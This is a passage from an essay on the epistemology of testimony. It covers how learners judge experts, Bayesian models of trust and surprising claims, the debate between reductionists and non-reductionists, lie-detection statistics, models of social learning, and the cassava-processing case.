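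Anderson is more hopeful than Levy because she thinks the evidence is easy to find once experts have reached a consensus. Until they do, she advises laypeople to suspend judgement. She tested this on climate change, using only what a person with a high-school education could find through a simple web search and the Wikipedia articles it led to. The articles reported a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to global warming. They also described a petition with more than 31,000 signatures against this view. *Scientific American* had sampled 30 of the signers who claimed a doctorate in climate science and found one active researcher among them.

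Anderson concedes that many people who could do this don't. She cites experiments in which Dan Kahan and his colleagues showed people the photographs and strong credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When an author warned of high risks, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values called him a trustworthy expert, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When he said the risks were low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second called him one. Even so, a Reuters Institute paper for journalists (2026) devotes a section to her criteria.

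Levy accepts that people use criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's and can gain knowledge this way. But he argues that the criteria only let people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. Anderson's searcher relies on Wikipedia to report the surveys correctly and on national academies to identify who is a scientist. A person who distrusts both would apply the same criteria to other institutions and reach the opposite conclusion.

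This point is strong for disputes in which one side has learned to imitate expertise. It is weaker for ordinary teaching, where usually no one is trying to imitate a physics lecturer. Extending trust is also reasonable if some of the original trust came from direct checks. Levy shows that the criteria can't replace those checks, and that someone who starts with the wrong sources may not be able to use the criteria to find better ones.

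### When a surprising claim costs a teacher trust

Learners often judge a source by what it says. If a stranger tells a learner that the earth is flat, she will probably conclude that he is unreliable. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann give a simple model of this in *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of their book on Bayesian reasoning. In the model, a source either always tells the truth or answers at random. The learner doesn't know which, so a single report changes both her belief in the claim and her trust in the source.

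Let h be the probability she gives the claim beforehand, r the probability that the source is reliable, and a the chance that a random source would assert the claim. After the source asserts it, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{claim true}) = \frac{h\,[\,r + (1-r)a\,]}{hr + (1-r)a} \qquad P(\text{source reliable}) = \frac{hr}{hr + (1-r)a}$$

Suppose she trusts a teacher with probability 0.8, and he tells her something she thinks has a 0.1 chance of being true. Let a be 0.5, so an unreliable teacher asserts the claim half the time, whether or not it is true. Out of 1,000 occasions when he could make this claim, he is reliable on 800. The claim is true on 80 of those, and he asserts it each time. On the other 200 he answers at random, so he asserts the claim 100 times, and it is true 10 of those times. In total he makes the claim on 180 occasions. It is true on 90 of them, so her belief in it rises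 from 0.1 to 0.5. He is reliable on only 80 of them, so her trust in him falls from 0.8 to about 0.44.

This is a reasonable response given what she knows, but it works against a teacher whose claims are surprising and true. Each new one lowers her trust in him further and makes her doubt the earlier ones as well. The table compares him with a series of independent teachers who all make the same surprising claim.

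| Reports so far | One teacher, a new claim each time: belief in each claim | Trust in him | Separate teachers, same claim: belief in the claim | Trust in each who has spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

After hearing three surprising truths, she is barely more inclined to believe any of them than she was at the start, and she has almost entirely stopped trusting the man who told her. A teacher who wrongly says the first claim is false agrees with what she already thought, so her trust in him rises from 0.8 to 0.88, and her confidence in the false belief rises from 90% to almost 99%.

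The surprising teacher can regain the learner's trust if someone else confirms what he said. In the right-hand columns of the table, trust falls after the first report and returns to its starting level after the second. Jens Koed Madsen and his co-authors tested this U-shaped prediction and found that participants trusted a source less after one unlikely report, then more as other sources agreed. Their trust fell again when they learned that the sources belonged to the same school of thought. If the learner instead verifies the teacher's first claim herself, her trust in him rises to 0.89, higher than before he surprised her.

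How much of her trust he loses also depends on how likely a random source was to say the same thing. If he names one of 100 equally likely answers, that answer has a prior probability of only 1%, but a random source would also have had a 1% chance of naming it. Her trust in him therefore stays at 0.8, and her belief in the answer rises from 1% to 80%.

This is also why Bovens and Hartmann find that an odd report from several independent witnesses can deserve more confidence than a plausible one. Suppose that witnesses are asked to name a culprit, that unreliable ones pick a suspect at random, and that each witness has an even chance of being reliable. If one witness names a man, the probability that he is guilty is 75% with two suspects and 55% with ten. If a second witness independently names the same man, the probability rises to 90% with two suspects and 93% with ten, because two unreliable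 witnesses are much less likely to pick the same man from ten suspects than from two.

In all these calculations, the learner judges the source by its own prior beliefs. Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow (2018) simulated how well this works. Their learner received ten reports from one source about a single claim and updated both its belief and its trust after each report. Its initial trust in the source was moderate, at about two-thirds. The researchers varied how often the source was right, from never to always, and ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. For comparison, they included a learner whose trust never changed.

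When the learners started with no idea whether the claim was true, adjusting trust did little to change how accurate they became. Neither learner could detect a source that was always wrong, because both began by trusting it a little, and its consistent falsehoods then looked the same as consistent truths. The learner that adjusted trust could also end up with different beliefs if the same reports arrived in a different order, which is hard to defend as rational. Adjusting trust worked better when the learner knew in advance how often claims of this sort were true. In the summary published with the simulation's code (*Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*), Merdes (2018) concludes that the strategy "fails systematically under uncharitable conditions" but can beat a fixed guess when the learner's background knowledge is accurate enough.

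A learner who judges teachers by what they say relies on background knowledge that came mostly from earlier teachers. This will help her find more good teachers if the early ones were good, but if they misled her, it will lead her to distrust the people who could correct her. To get out of this, she has to compare what a source says with what actually happened, as people do when they keep a track record.

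### A source that is truthful only where someone can check

A track record covers only the claims that someone has checked, and a source may do worse on the others. In Levy's example, a driver whose new brake pads work well has evidence that her mechanic is good at replacing brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. A mechanic could therefore have a perfect repair record and still sell a lot of unnecessary work.

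Suppose a man hires a genealogist to trace his family. He can check the last three generations with his relatives, and she gets all of them right. She makes up everyone before 1800 and includes a few dukes. From his point of view, she may be honest throughout, or she may be truthful about everything he can check and false about the rest. Both hypotheses predict exactly the same record:

$$P(\text{record} \mid \text{honest}) = P(\text{record} \mid \text{selective}) = 1$$

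By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses can't change the odds between them. If a client starts out thinking there is a 90% chance that his genealogist is honest and a 10% chance that she lies only where she expects no check, he should think the same after 3,000 successful checks of the kind she expects. Those checks can expose a careless genealogist, who would have made mistakes in the recent generations too, but they can't expose a selective liar.

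Such a source can be honest. A doctor soon finds out whether her cream cured a rash, but she may never find out whether her advice about diet lengthened anyone's life. She could sincerely believe in both the cream and the advice and be right only about the cream, because patients come back and correct her only about that.

Goldman's eclipse example has a similar limitation. Everyone knows in advance when they can check the prediction, so a fraud who wanted people's trust on other subjects could copy it from an almanac. A record of correct eclipse predictions is good evidence that someone can get eclipses right, but much weaker evidence for claims she makes that no one expects to check.

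Checks that the source cannot predict are far more informative. Suppose an archive puts some eighteenth-century parish registers online ten years later, and the man looks up an ancestor from 1760. If the genealogist made up everyone before 1800, this ancestor won't be there. If he is there, with the right parents, that one entry shows that she did not invent everything she thought was beyond checking.

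A more cautious liar would mix her inventions with real research. Suppose that one in ten of the entries she expects no one to check is false, and that the man can now look up some of these entries at random. He needs 29 lookups to have a 95% chance of finding a false one, just as the hiker needed 29 trees. The sampling argument works again because the genealogist can no longer restrict the checks to her true claims.

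The prospect of such checks may also make her more honest. If each invented ancestor has a 5% chance of being exposed by a newly found record, and these chances are independent, then someone who invents 59 ancestors has about a 95% chance of being caught. That risk will deter her only if she still cares about her reputation when she is caught. The chances may also not be independent, since a single register could expose all of her inventions or none.

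A learner can create this kind of uncertainty herself by letting a teacher finish and then checking a few of his claims at random. This works only if the teacher believes that almost any of his claims could be checked. If the genealogist knows that a fire destroyed all the parish's records from before 1750, she can invent what she likes about those years, and checking her claims about later years won't expose the inventions.

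## Whether accepting without checking can be justified

A learner who checks a few of a teacher's claims at random still accepts all the others unchecked. Philosophers disagree about when she is justified in doing so. They call this the question of testimony, meaning any spoken or written assertion that a hearer may believe on the speaker's word. Roughly, a belief is justified if the person has good enough grounds for it or formed it in a good enough way. A justified belief can still be false. For example, a traveller who reads in the official timetable that her train leaves at nine is justified in believing it, even if the railway printed the wrong time.

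### Three claims that conflict

The debate turns on three claims that each sound right but cannot all be true:

- People are justified in most of what they believe on the word of others.
- A hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons don't ultimately rest on testimony too.
- People seldom have reasons of that kind.

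Reductionists, such as David Hume in the eighteenth century and Elizabeth Fricker in recent decades, accept the demand that hearers have positive reasons to believe a speaker, and argue that people can often meet it. They think testimony reduces to more basic sources of belief. The hearer perceives that someone has spoken, remembers how such reports turned out before, and infers that this one is probably true. Non-reductionists, such as Thomas Reid in Hume's day and Tony Coady and Tyler Burge more recently, reject the demand and think a hearer has a right to believe a speaker unless she has some reason not to. Both sides want to avoid the conclusion that most of what people learn from others is unjustified, which would follow if the demand were right and people couldn't meet it.

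### Whether hearers can have the reasons Hume wanted

Hume wrote in 1748 that people trust witnesses because they are "accustomed to find a conformity" between testimony and reality. Philosophers call this view global reductionism, because it requires a reason to think that testimony in general is reliable. To get one, a learner would have to confirm many reports about history, medicine, biology and everything else people tell her about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hardly anyone has the time or resources to do this. She can't have others do the checking either, because trusting their results starts the regress of vouching.

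Coady argues that Hume overlooked this shortage of evidence. Hume remarks that nobody has observed a dead man come to life in any age or country, but he could know about ages other than his own only from testimony. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, accepts this criticism and considers a way to answer it. A learner could first check the people she knows, then trust their judgement about people they know, and so eventually come to trust strangers. Lipton doubts that this works, because a few direct checks would have to support an enormous number of beliefs.

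Coady also argues, more ambitiously, that Hume's demand makes no sense. The demand seems to allow for the discovery that all testimony is false, but if everything people said were false, nobody could learn what their words meant. Lipton replies that Hume only needs it to be true that any single report could be false. Some testimony has to be true in any case, because when one person flatly denies what another has said, one of them is right. Lipton can imagine a community of more cautious people, or better observers, who could meet Hume's demand. Coady's case is therefore stronger when it rests on how little actual people have observed.

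Even a learner with enough evidence would know only how reliable people are on average, which may not help her much. Her friends are probably very reliable about what music they like and less so about politics. Local reductionists such as Fricker therefore ask for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular subject and occasion. If a friend says he has a puppy, the learner may have good reasons of her own to believe him, because she has visited after similar announcements and seen the animal.

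Young children are a problem for local reductionism. A three-year-old hasn't lived long enough to confirm much of what her parents say, yet it seems wrong to call everything she learns from them unjustified. Critics also describe a traveller in a foreign city who asks a stranger where her hotel is and is told it is three blocks away. She knows almost nothing about him, but she seems justified in believing him. The philosopher Tim Kenyon answers that she can draw on other information about the situation. She will also find out within a few minutes whether he was right, and few learners can check a theory that quickly.

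Fricker accounts for children by requiring positive reasons only of adults. But adults judge speakers partly by what they learned as children, so their reasons may rest on beliefs they once accepted without such reasons. On another hybrid view, the hearer needs only enough reason to make trust not irrational, but the speaker must in fact be reliable. This makes justification easier for the hearer to get, but it then depends partly on the speaker's reliability, which the hearer may be unable to check.

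### A right to believe

Reid thought that people are born with a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what they hear. He compared testimony with perception, since nobody has to prove that her eyes are reliable before believing them. Under Burge's Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept anything that is presented to her as true and that she understands, unless she has stronger reasons not to. She doesn't need to be able to explain this entitlement. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, reads Burge as saying that only reasons available to her can cancel the entitlement, so she doesn't have to look for reasons to doubt what she is told.

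The comparison with perception is weakest in the cases that worry Valiant, where speakers, unlike eyes, have an interest in misleading people.

Coady looks for support in the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that anyone who interprets a speaker as wrong about nearly everything has misunderstood the language. If so, people must agree about most things. Fricker objects that the beliefs people are bound to share are mostly too obvious to mention. Davidson's argument may guarantee that a lecturer and his students agree that chairs are solid, but it guarantees nothing about what he says in the lecture. Lipton adds that people who agree could all be wrong.

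Opponents of non-reductionism say that it permits gullibility. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, someone sees aliens drop a notebook. It appears to be written in English and to report that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. She has no reason to doubt or to trust the report, since she doesn't know whether aliens keep diaries or write fiction. Believing it seems irrational, although the presumptive right would allow it. Someone reading an anonymous post on an unfamiliar website is in much the same position.

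### Physicists who cannot check their own paper

Requiring people to have their own evidence for what they believe causes trouble even for experts. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) starts with beliefs he holds without evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of the carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them but not for all of them.

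Hardwig considers a layperson B who has good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe some claim. B's reasons concern A's training and inquiry, and Hardwig doesn't count them as evidence for the claim itself. B may be unable to repeat, judge, or even understand A's work. Hardwig, who struggled with freshman calculus, says he may never be able to get the evidence for relativity, however hard he tries. If this inability made B's belief irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each would hold a smaller share of the evidence. Hardwig finds this absurd and concludes that B's belief is rational. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through for himself would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

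Scientists are in B's position too. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors that reports how often a beam of photons produces particles with a property called charm. William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig that the team spent about 50 person-years building equipment and improving the accelerator, and about 50 more collecting data. They then split into five groups to go through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events, and found 47 charm events. One group spent 60 person-years analysing about a third of the data.

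These figures add up to 160 person-years, or four careers of 40 years, not counting the other groups' analysis. Many of the authors wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. A physicist who repeated everything alone would also be wasting his time, since Bugg expected another group to produce considerably better results within three years. Hardwig observes that scientists repeat one another's experiments only when the result is important and something about it looks suspicious.

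If knowledge requires having the evidence, then no single author knows what the paper reports. Hardwig suggests that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the knower is the whole community of physicists.

The example counts strongly against the idea that everyone should check everything, but it is less of a problem for reductionists than it first appears. The authors met to argue over the analysis and the draft, so they had some chance to find out who was careful. This gave them positive reasons to trust one another, at least some of which came from personal contact. Outsiders who read the paper have far fewer such reasons. Hardwig admits that a layperson can spot only the more obvious quacks and will sometimes defer to a fraud. When experts disagree and she can't rank them, he thinks she must suspend belief or choose on some nonrational basis.

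### Whether a hearer has to monitor

Fricker thinks a hearer should at least monitor speakers, which means staying alert, often unconsciously, to signs that they are insincere or incompetent. She calls views without this requirement "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Sanford Goldberg illustrates the worry about gullibility with a character named Polyanna, who believes whatever anyone tells her. When a speaker happens to tell her the truth, it seems odd to say that she knows it, because she would have believed a lie just as readily.

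Herbert asks what monitoring adds if its purpose is reliability. This redundancy challenge is aimed at reliabilists, who follow Alvin Goldman in holding that a belief is justified when the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. If a jar contains 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones, someone who wants mostly red marbles could inspect each one, but she would also get mostly red ones blindfolded. Similarly, if most speakers are honest, a hearer who believes everything will mostly believe truths. Her process is already reliable, so a reliabilist can't say that she must monitor to be justified.

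Herbert grants, for the sake of argument, that monitoring makes a reliable process more reliable, but he denies that this makes monitoring necessary. If shops started selling spectacles more accurate than the human eye, people without them would still know what they saw. He allows that monitoring theorists could defend their requirement on other grounds, for instance by arguing that Polyanna is irrational or lacks an intellectual virtue. But a strict reliabilist has to accept that Polyanna's way of forming beliefs is fine as long as she lives among honest people.

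Whether accepting without checking is justified depends on how honest speakers are. Herbert infers from social norms, rather than from a count of lies, that most are honest. On this view, lying is the exception because liars feel guilt, their victims resent them, and third parties disapprove. But these penalties work partly because some hearers catch liars, and speakers might become less honest if nobody checked what they said. Herbert would answer that people who have absorbed the norm against lying follow it even when nobody is watching.

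Honest speakers can also be wrong. The norm gives speakers a motive to say what they believe, but a sincere teacher of astrology does that too. A high rate of honesty therefore gives someone asking for directions more reason to trust the answer than it gives a student learning a theory.

### What monitoring achieves in numbers

Research on lie detection suggests how much monitoring improves on blind trust. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies with 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. On average, the judges correctly identified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. When half the statements are lies, that makes 54% overall, compared with 50% by guessing.

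Suppose a hearer with these averages hears 1,000 statements, of which 900 are honest and 100 are lies, and suppose for simplicity that all the honest ones are true. If she believes everything, 90% of her new beliefs are true. If she believes only what seems honest to her, about 91% are true, because she accepts 549 truths and 53 lies. But she also rejects 398 statements, of which 351 (88%) are true, so she misses 39% of the truths she hears.

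More generally, if a share h of the statements is true, the share of true ones among those she accepts is

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{0.61\,h}{0.61\,h + 0.53\,(1-h)}$$

| Honest statements | Accepted claims that are true, believing everything | Accepted claims that are true, monitoring | Lies accepted per 1,000 statements, believing everything | Lies accepted, monitoring | Truths rejected, monitoring |
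|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99.1% | 10 | 5 | 386 |
| 90% | 90% | 91.2% | 100 | 53 | 351 |
| 50% | 50% | 53.5% | 500 | 265 | 195 |
| 10% | 10% | 11.3% | 900 | 477 | 39 |

Monitoring cuts the number of lies she believes by almost half, but whether that is worth the lost truths depends on what is at stake. At 90% honesty, she avoids 47 lies and loses 351 truths, so monitoring is worthwhile only if believing a lie is on average at least about seven and a half times as bad as missing a truth. That may well be so for a phone call asking for her bank details. For a warning about lilies, missing a truth is worse, because a cat owner who wrongly rejects the warning may lose the cat, while one who wrongly believes it only gives up a bouquet.

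Timothy Levine and his colleagues tested how the mix of truths and lies affects how accurately people tell them apart. They recorded two students making honest and deceptive statements and cut the recordings into sequences that were 75%, 50% or 25% honest. Judges were more accurate when more of the statements were honest, largely because people call most statements honest whatever they hear. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian concludes that where speakers are honest enough for monitoring to be reliable, blind trust is reliable too.

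These experiments probably underestimate how well people detect lies in ordinary life. The judges typically watched short videos of strangers, so they had to rely on cues such as fidgeting and tone of voice. Herbert accepts that such tests reveal little about a hearer's ability to notice a conflict with what she already knows. If 90% of the claims she heard were honest, and her background knowledge let her catch 80% of the lies while rejecting only 5% of the truths, almost 98% of the claims she accepted would be true. But a student knows least about the subjects she is just starting to learn. Some people may also detect lies better than the averages suggest. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman found that a minority of psychotherapists and police officers detect lies well in their own line of work. Bond and DePaulo dispute that such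 differences are real, using a method that corrects for the measurement errors of short tests.

### When the source is hostile

The last row of the table describes a source that lies nine times out of ten. Monitoring raises the share of truths among accepted claims from 10% to 11%, and the hearer would do far better to ignore the source. But to do that she has to know that it is hostile, and monitoring gives her little help in finding out. Seeming honest raises the odds that a statement is true by a factor of only 0.61/0.53, or about 1.15. For 90% of the claims she accepts to be true, she would need a factor of 9 if half of a source's statements were lies, and a factor of 81 for the source in the last row.

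The result could be worse than the table suggests, because a hostile source can practise lying. Monitoring is useless if the source's lies seem honest as often as its truths do, and harmful if they seem honest more often. For example, if the source is honest half the time and hearers believe 70% of its lies but only 61% of its truths, 47% of the claims they accept would be true, compared with 50% if they believed everything. Herbert's redundancy challenge still holds here, though in a less comforting form, because monitoring at the level found in these experiments also fails where blind trust fails.

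### Rational people with false beliefs

Neil Levy thinks deference is rational even for many people whom it misleads. He doubts that novices can identify experts unless they already trust the right sources. In *What should educators do about bad beliefs?*, Levy (2026) calls a belief bad if it contradicts settled expert opinion, as the belief that vaccines cause autism does. He argues that people with bad beliefs mostly got them the way other people get their beliefs, from sources they trust. A layperson can't collect the data on vaccines herself, so she looks for people who seem competent and well disposed towards her. A partisan voter finds both qualities in her own party's leaders. If they reject climate science, she will probably reject it too, using the same method that leads another voter to accept it.

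On this account, the fault lies in a polluted environment, where unreliable sources look trustworthy to intelligent people. Distrust can also be a reasonable response to experience. Levy notes that distrust of official health advice is highest in groups that have the worst health and a history of suffering medical neglect and unethical experiments.

It is hard to believe that anyone could rationally conclude that lizard people run the world. Levy replies that many people who tell pollsters such things don't believe them. He and his colleagues asked 1,044 Australians about six known conspiracy theories and one the researchers had invented, that the Canadian army is breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. People who endorsed the invented theory endorsed an average of 4.08 of the other six, compared with 0.50 among those who didn't. More than half of those who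 endorsed it also said both that 5G networks spread the coronavirus and that the virus doesn't exist. This is good evidence that surveys exaggerate how many people hold bizarre beliefs. Levy therefore has fewer believers to account for, but the survey doesn't show that the sincere ones are rational.

In *Bad Beliefs*, a review of Levy's 2022 book of the same title, the philosopher Alex Worsnip agrees that laypeople must defer on complex scientific questions. But he objects that climate sceptics know many people disagree with them, so Levy has to explain why they are entitled to give their own side so much more weight. Levy answers, in the book and again in 2026, that people who share our values are less likely to exploit us. Worsnip replies that politicians exploit their own supporters too, and that a sincere ally can still be badly wrong about the climate. Someone born into a different family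 would have had different allies, but that doesn't make either group more reliable. If a layperson really can't tell which side to trust, he thinks she should suspend judgement, which would excuse her for not believing the scientists but not for believing that they are wrong.

A small calculation shows where the two part ways. Suppose a voter starts out undecided about a claim, which her party's leaders deny and scientists assert, and that the two groups err independently. If she thinks the leaders are right 90% of the time on such questions and the scientists 60%, the probability that the leaders are right this time is

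$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6} \approx 0.86$$

If she trusted both groups equally, her confidence would be 50%, and she should suspend judgement as Worsnip advises. Levy can say that 86% is the right answer given her starting trust, but Worsnip asks what entitles her to start with 90% trust in one group and 60% in the other. Levy's remarks about shared values don't adequately answer this when the question is about the atmosphere. Levy concedes that we can't yet tell from the evidence whether people process political information rationally or bend it to suit themselves. His argument makes it plausible that many people with false beliefs reason no worse than their neighbours, but it doesn't establish that either group's initial trust was reasonable.

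In *Bad Beliefs*, another review of the book, Schliesser (2022) doubts that a clean environment was ever the normal condition. Parties and interest groups want decisions that favour them, whether or not voters become better informed, so some will always have a motive to confuse people. He adds that science can be polluted from within, citing the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that arguments for tariffs kept appearing in respectable journals long after economists had settled the question, because some people made a living from such arguments. A learner who defers only to scholars would meet those arguments too.

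### What a justified learner still lacks

Two equally careful students might each hear 7,300 claims a year from teachers with good credentials and a confident manner. Suppose the first student's teachers are right 90% of the time and the second's 10%. If both students believed everything, the first would acquire 730 false beliefs and the second 6,570.

On the theory that justification depends only on the reasons available to a learner, the second student may be just as justified as the first. A reliabilist would say that she isn't justified, because believing teachers at her school mostly produces false beliefs, but she has no way of noticing this. Neither theory changes how many of the claims she could verify. If she monitored her teachers as well as the average judge in the lie-detection studies, she would end the year with about 3,480 false beliefs and 445 true ones.

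## How well people guard against false teaching

Lie-detection studies may exaggerate how defenceless people are. Valiant, however, thinks people are "easy prey to those who seek to influence us" because they take in information much better than they evaluate it. Some research on how people copy one another supports him, but some psychologists think people are, if anything, too suspicious.

### Why evolution might favour blind copying

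A rat that copies an older rat's diet is less likely to eat poison than one that tries unfamiliar foods, but it doesn't find out which new foods it can eat. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, used a simple model to show that a species in which copying evolved isn't necessarily better off for it. Many scientists had assumed it must be, since copying saves trouble.

Rogers imagines a species called the snerdwump, whose environment is always in one of two states. Each state has its own right behaviour, which adds b to an animal's fitness (roughly, its expected number of offspring), while the wrong behaviour subtracts b. Some snerdwumps investigate the environment themselves. They always find the right behaviour, but the effort uses up a share c of the benefit. The others copy a random member of the previous generation, which takes no effort. In each generation, a disturbance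 occurs with probability u, after which the two states are equally likely.

If w is the baseline fitness, an animal that investigates always has fitness w + b(1 − c). A copier's fitness depends on the share p of the population that copies. It may copy an animal that copied another, and so on back to one that actually investigated, and the information is reliable only if no disturbance has happened since. Adding up all the possible chains gives

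$$\text{copier's fitness} = w + \frac{b(1-p)(1-u)}{1-p(1-u)}$$

Suppose w and b are both 1, a disturbance comes once every ten generations on average, and investigating uses up half the benefit.

| Share of the population that copies | Fitness of a copier | Fitness of an investigator | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 60% | 1.78 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 89% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
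| Everyone | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The first copiers do very well because nearly every animal they copy has investigated. As copiers multiply, they increasingly copy one another, and their information gets older. Natural selection favours them while they do better than investigators, so their share rises to 89%. By then average fitness has fallen back to 1.50, the same as if no snerdwump had ever copied. *Model 18*, an online tutorial, simulates a version with 10,000 animals in which investigators find the right behaviour only half the time. Copiers grew to about 80% of the population, and average fitness was again no higher than the investigators'.

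The model explains blind trust better than Valiant's suggestion that our ancestors lived in a world that didn't mislead them, because it deals with learning from others. It also doesn't require anyone to lie, since the copiers' false information is merely out of date. But real animals can both copy and investigate. In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) added a "critical social learner", which copies first and investigates only if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. They found that this strategy always does better than pure copying and typically does better than pure investigation. Once it is common, other strategies can't displace it unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very fast, or copying takes much more effort than investigating.

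A critical social learner must be able to tell when the result of copying is unsatisfactory. In the example above, a copied behaviour is wrong only about 5% of the time if everyone corrects their mistakes. Suppose instead that the whole population uses this strategy, but each animal with the wrong behaviour has only some chance of noticing.

| Chance of noticing a wrong behaviour | Share who end up behaving correctly | Average fitness |
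|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.98 |
| 50% | 95% | 1.89 |
| 10% | 76% | 1.51 |
| 1% | 55% | 1.09 |

Animals that notice half their mistakes still do nearly as well as possible, because their descendants get further chances to notice the rest. If they notice one mistake in ten, they do about as well as if they had all investigated from the start, but they do much worse if they notice only one in a hundred. So copying first and checking later works for a cake recipe, where one bite reveals a failure, but not for a practice whose harm takes decades to appear.

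### A poisonous root and an unexplained recipe

Bitter varieties of cassava, a starchy root, release cyanide when people eat them. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* quotes long passages about cassava from evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate them into liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

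Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who wonders whether all the steps in preparing manioc are necessary. She decides that their purpose is to remove the bitter taste, finds that boiling does this much faster, and has more time for her children. Nobody feels ill at first, but boiling leaves some of the cyanide behind, and years later her family develops goitres, nerve damage or paralysis. Like a critical social learner, she copied the recipe, changed it and watched for bad results, but they came too late to warn her.

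Henrich calls such a recipe causally opaque, meaning that its users can't readily work out what each step does. He argues that natural selection has favoured people who often trust inherited practices over their own judgement.

His mother is hypothetical, but researchers have found women who did shorten the process. In *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, Banea, Poulter and Rosling studied villages affected by konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently paralyses the legs. After a new highway opened in 1975, traders came to buy cassava and wanted roots that had soaked for less time, because well-soaked ones broke up on the lorries. Women in the villages told the researchers that they often soaked roots for only one or two nights instead of three. In a neighbouring region without konzo, all 20 women interviewed soaked theirs for at least four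 nights.

This supports Henrich's claim that dropping steps is dangerous, but the women hadn't reasoned their way into dropping them, and poverty harmed them more than thinking for themselves did. They knew that short-soaked roots could make people sick within hours, and 58% of the 50 women interviewed in the affected area said they took shortcuts to sell more. Cyanide may not be the only cause of the disease, since *Konzo* (Nzwalo and Cliff, 2011) associates the disease with cyanide combined with a low-protein diet.

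The same study gives better evidence of how opaque the process is. The researchers had two local women prepare roots using three shortened methods, expecting that longer soaking and drying would leave less cyanide. Flour from small pounded pieces soaked for one night contained 26 milligrams per kilogram, while flour from pieces soaked for two nights contained 185, both above the safe limit of 10. The researchers attribute the difference to the softer two-night pieces drying so quickly that the chemical breakdown stopped early. A woman who assumed that a second night of soaking made the flour safer would have been wrong, as the researchers were. They suggest that the best advice in the region may be as simple as "Stick to grandmother's methods."

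Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans follow their cassava recipe blindly. The steps up to boiling take the most work, and anyone can see that they remove the bitterness and prevent violent sickness. Only the wait before baking seems to require faith. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, who had done most of the primary research on Tukanoan cassava, whether waiting affected the taste. She said it gives the bread a more sourdough-like flavour and a better texture, and that people often comment on how well a woman makes it. People might therefore complain if a cook skipped the wait. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may like this flavour only because they grew up with it, and propose testing this by offering both kinds of bread to people from other cultures.

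If they are right, the Tukanoans do have a reason for waiting, but it is flavour rather than cyanide. Someone who showed them a quicker way to get the same flavour could remove their protection from cyanide without anyone noticing. Some of the harm would be hard for parents to see. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* cites research that found cognitive impairment in otherwise healthy schoolchildren from areas with konzo, compared with children from elsewhere.

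Being willing to follow unexplained instructions can also help. *Control of konzo in DRC using the wetting method on cassava flour*, by Banea, Nahimana and colleagues, describes a project that taught every woman in one Congolese village to add a step, wetting the flour. The women did so willingly, and the cyanide fell below the safe limit. They couldn't see or measure the cyanide in their flour, so they would probably have gone on eating it if they had refused to follow instructions they couldn't check.

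### Copying steps that do nothing

Psychologists have also studied in the laboratory whether people copy unexplained steps. In a typical experiment, a participant watches someone push, lift, poke and tap a large box with doors and holes, using simple tools, to open it and take out a toy or a snack. Some of the steps clearly do nothing to open the box. The participant then gets a turn, and the researchers see whether he leaves those steps out.

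According to Henrich's summary, children and adults both tend to copy the useless steps, even when they are alone and think the experiment is over, and even after the researchers tell them to leave such steps out. Psychologists call this overimitation. People in the Kalahari Desert, whose communities lived by foraging until recent decades, copy at least as faithfully as Western undergraduates.

Henrich reports that overimitation, the copying of unnecessary steps, increases with age when it is hard enough to see how the task works. *Model 18* suggests that members of a species with culture should mostly copy when young and experiment more as they get older. These claims are compatible if adults experiment mainly where they can see the results.

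Overimitation doesn't prove that people believe whatever anyone tells them. Tapping a box takes a second, so copying a useless tap is an easy precaution against having missed something. A participant can also copy the tap without believing that it does anything. People copy more when the demonstrator is older and has higher prestige, so they aren't copying indiscriminately.

Valiant's own example of trust in authority has a similar limitation, because it is better evidence that people obey than that they believe. He cites experiments from the 1960s in which the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks for mistakes in a word test. The shocks were fake, and the other person was working for Milgram. Most participants carried on even when that person pleaded for them to stop. The experiments do offer some evidence of belief, because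 the participants also accepted Milgram's false account of what he was testing.

### Why speakers are mostly honest

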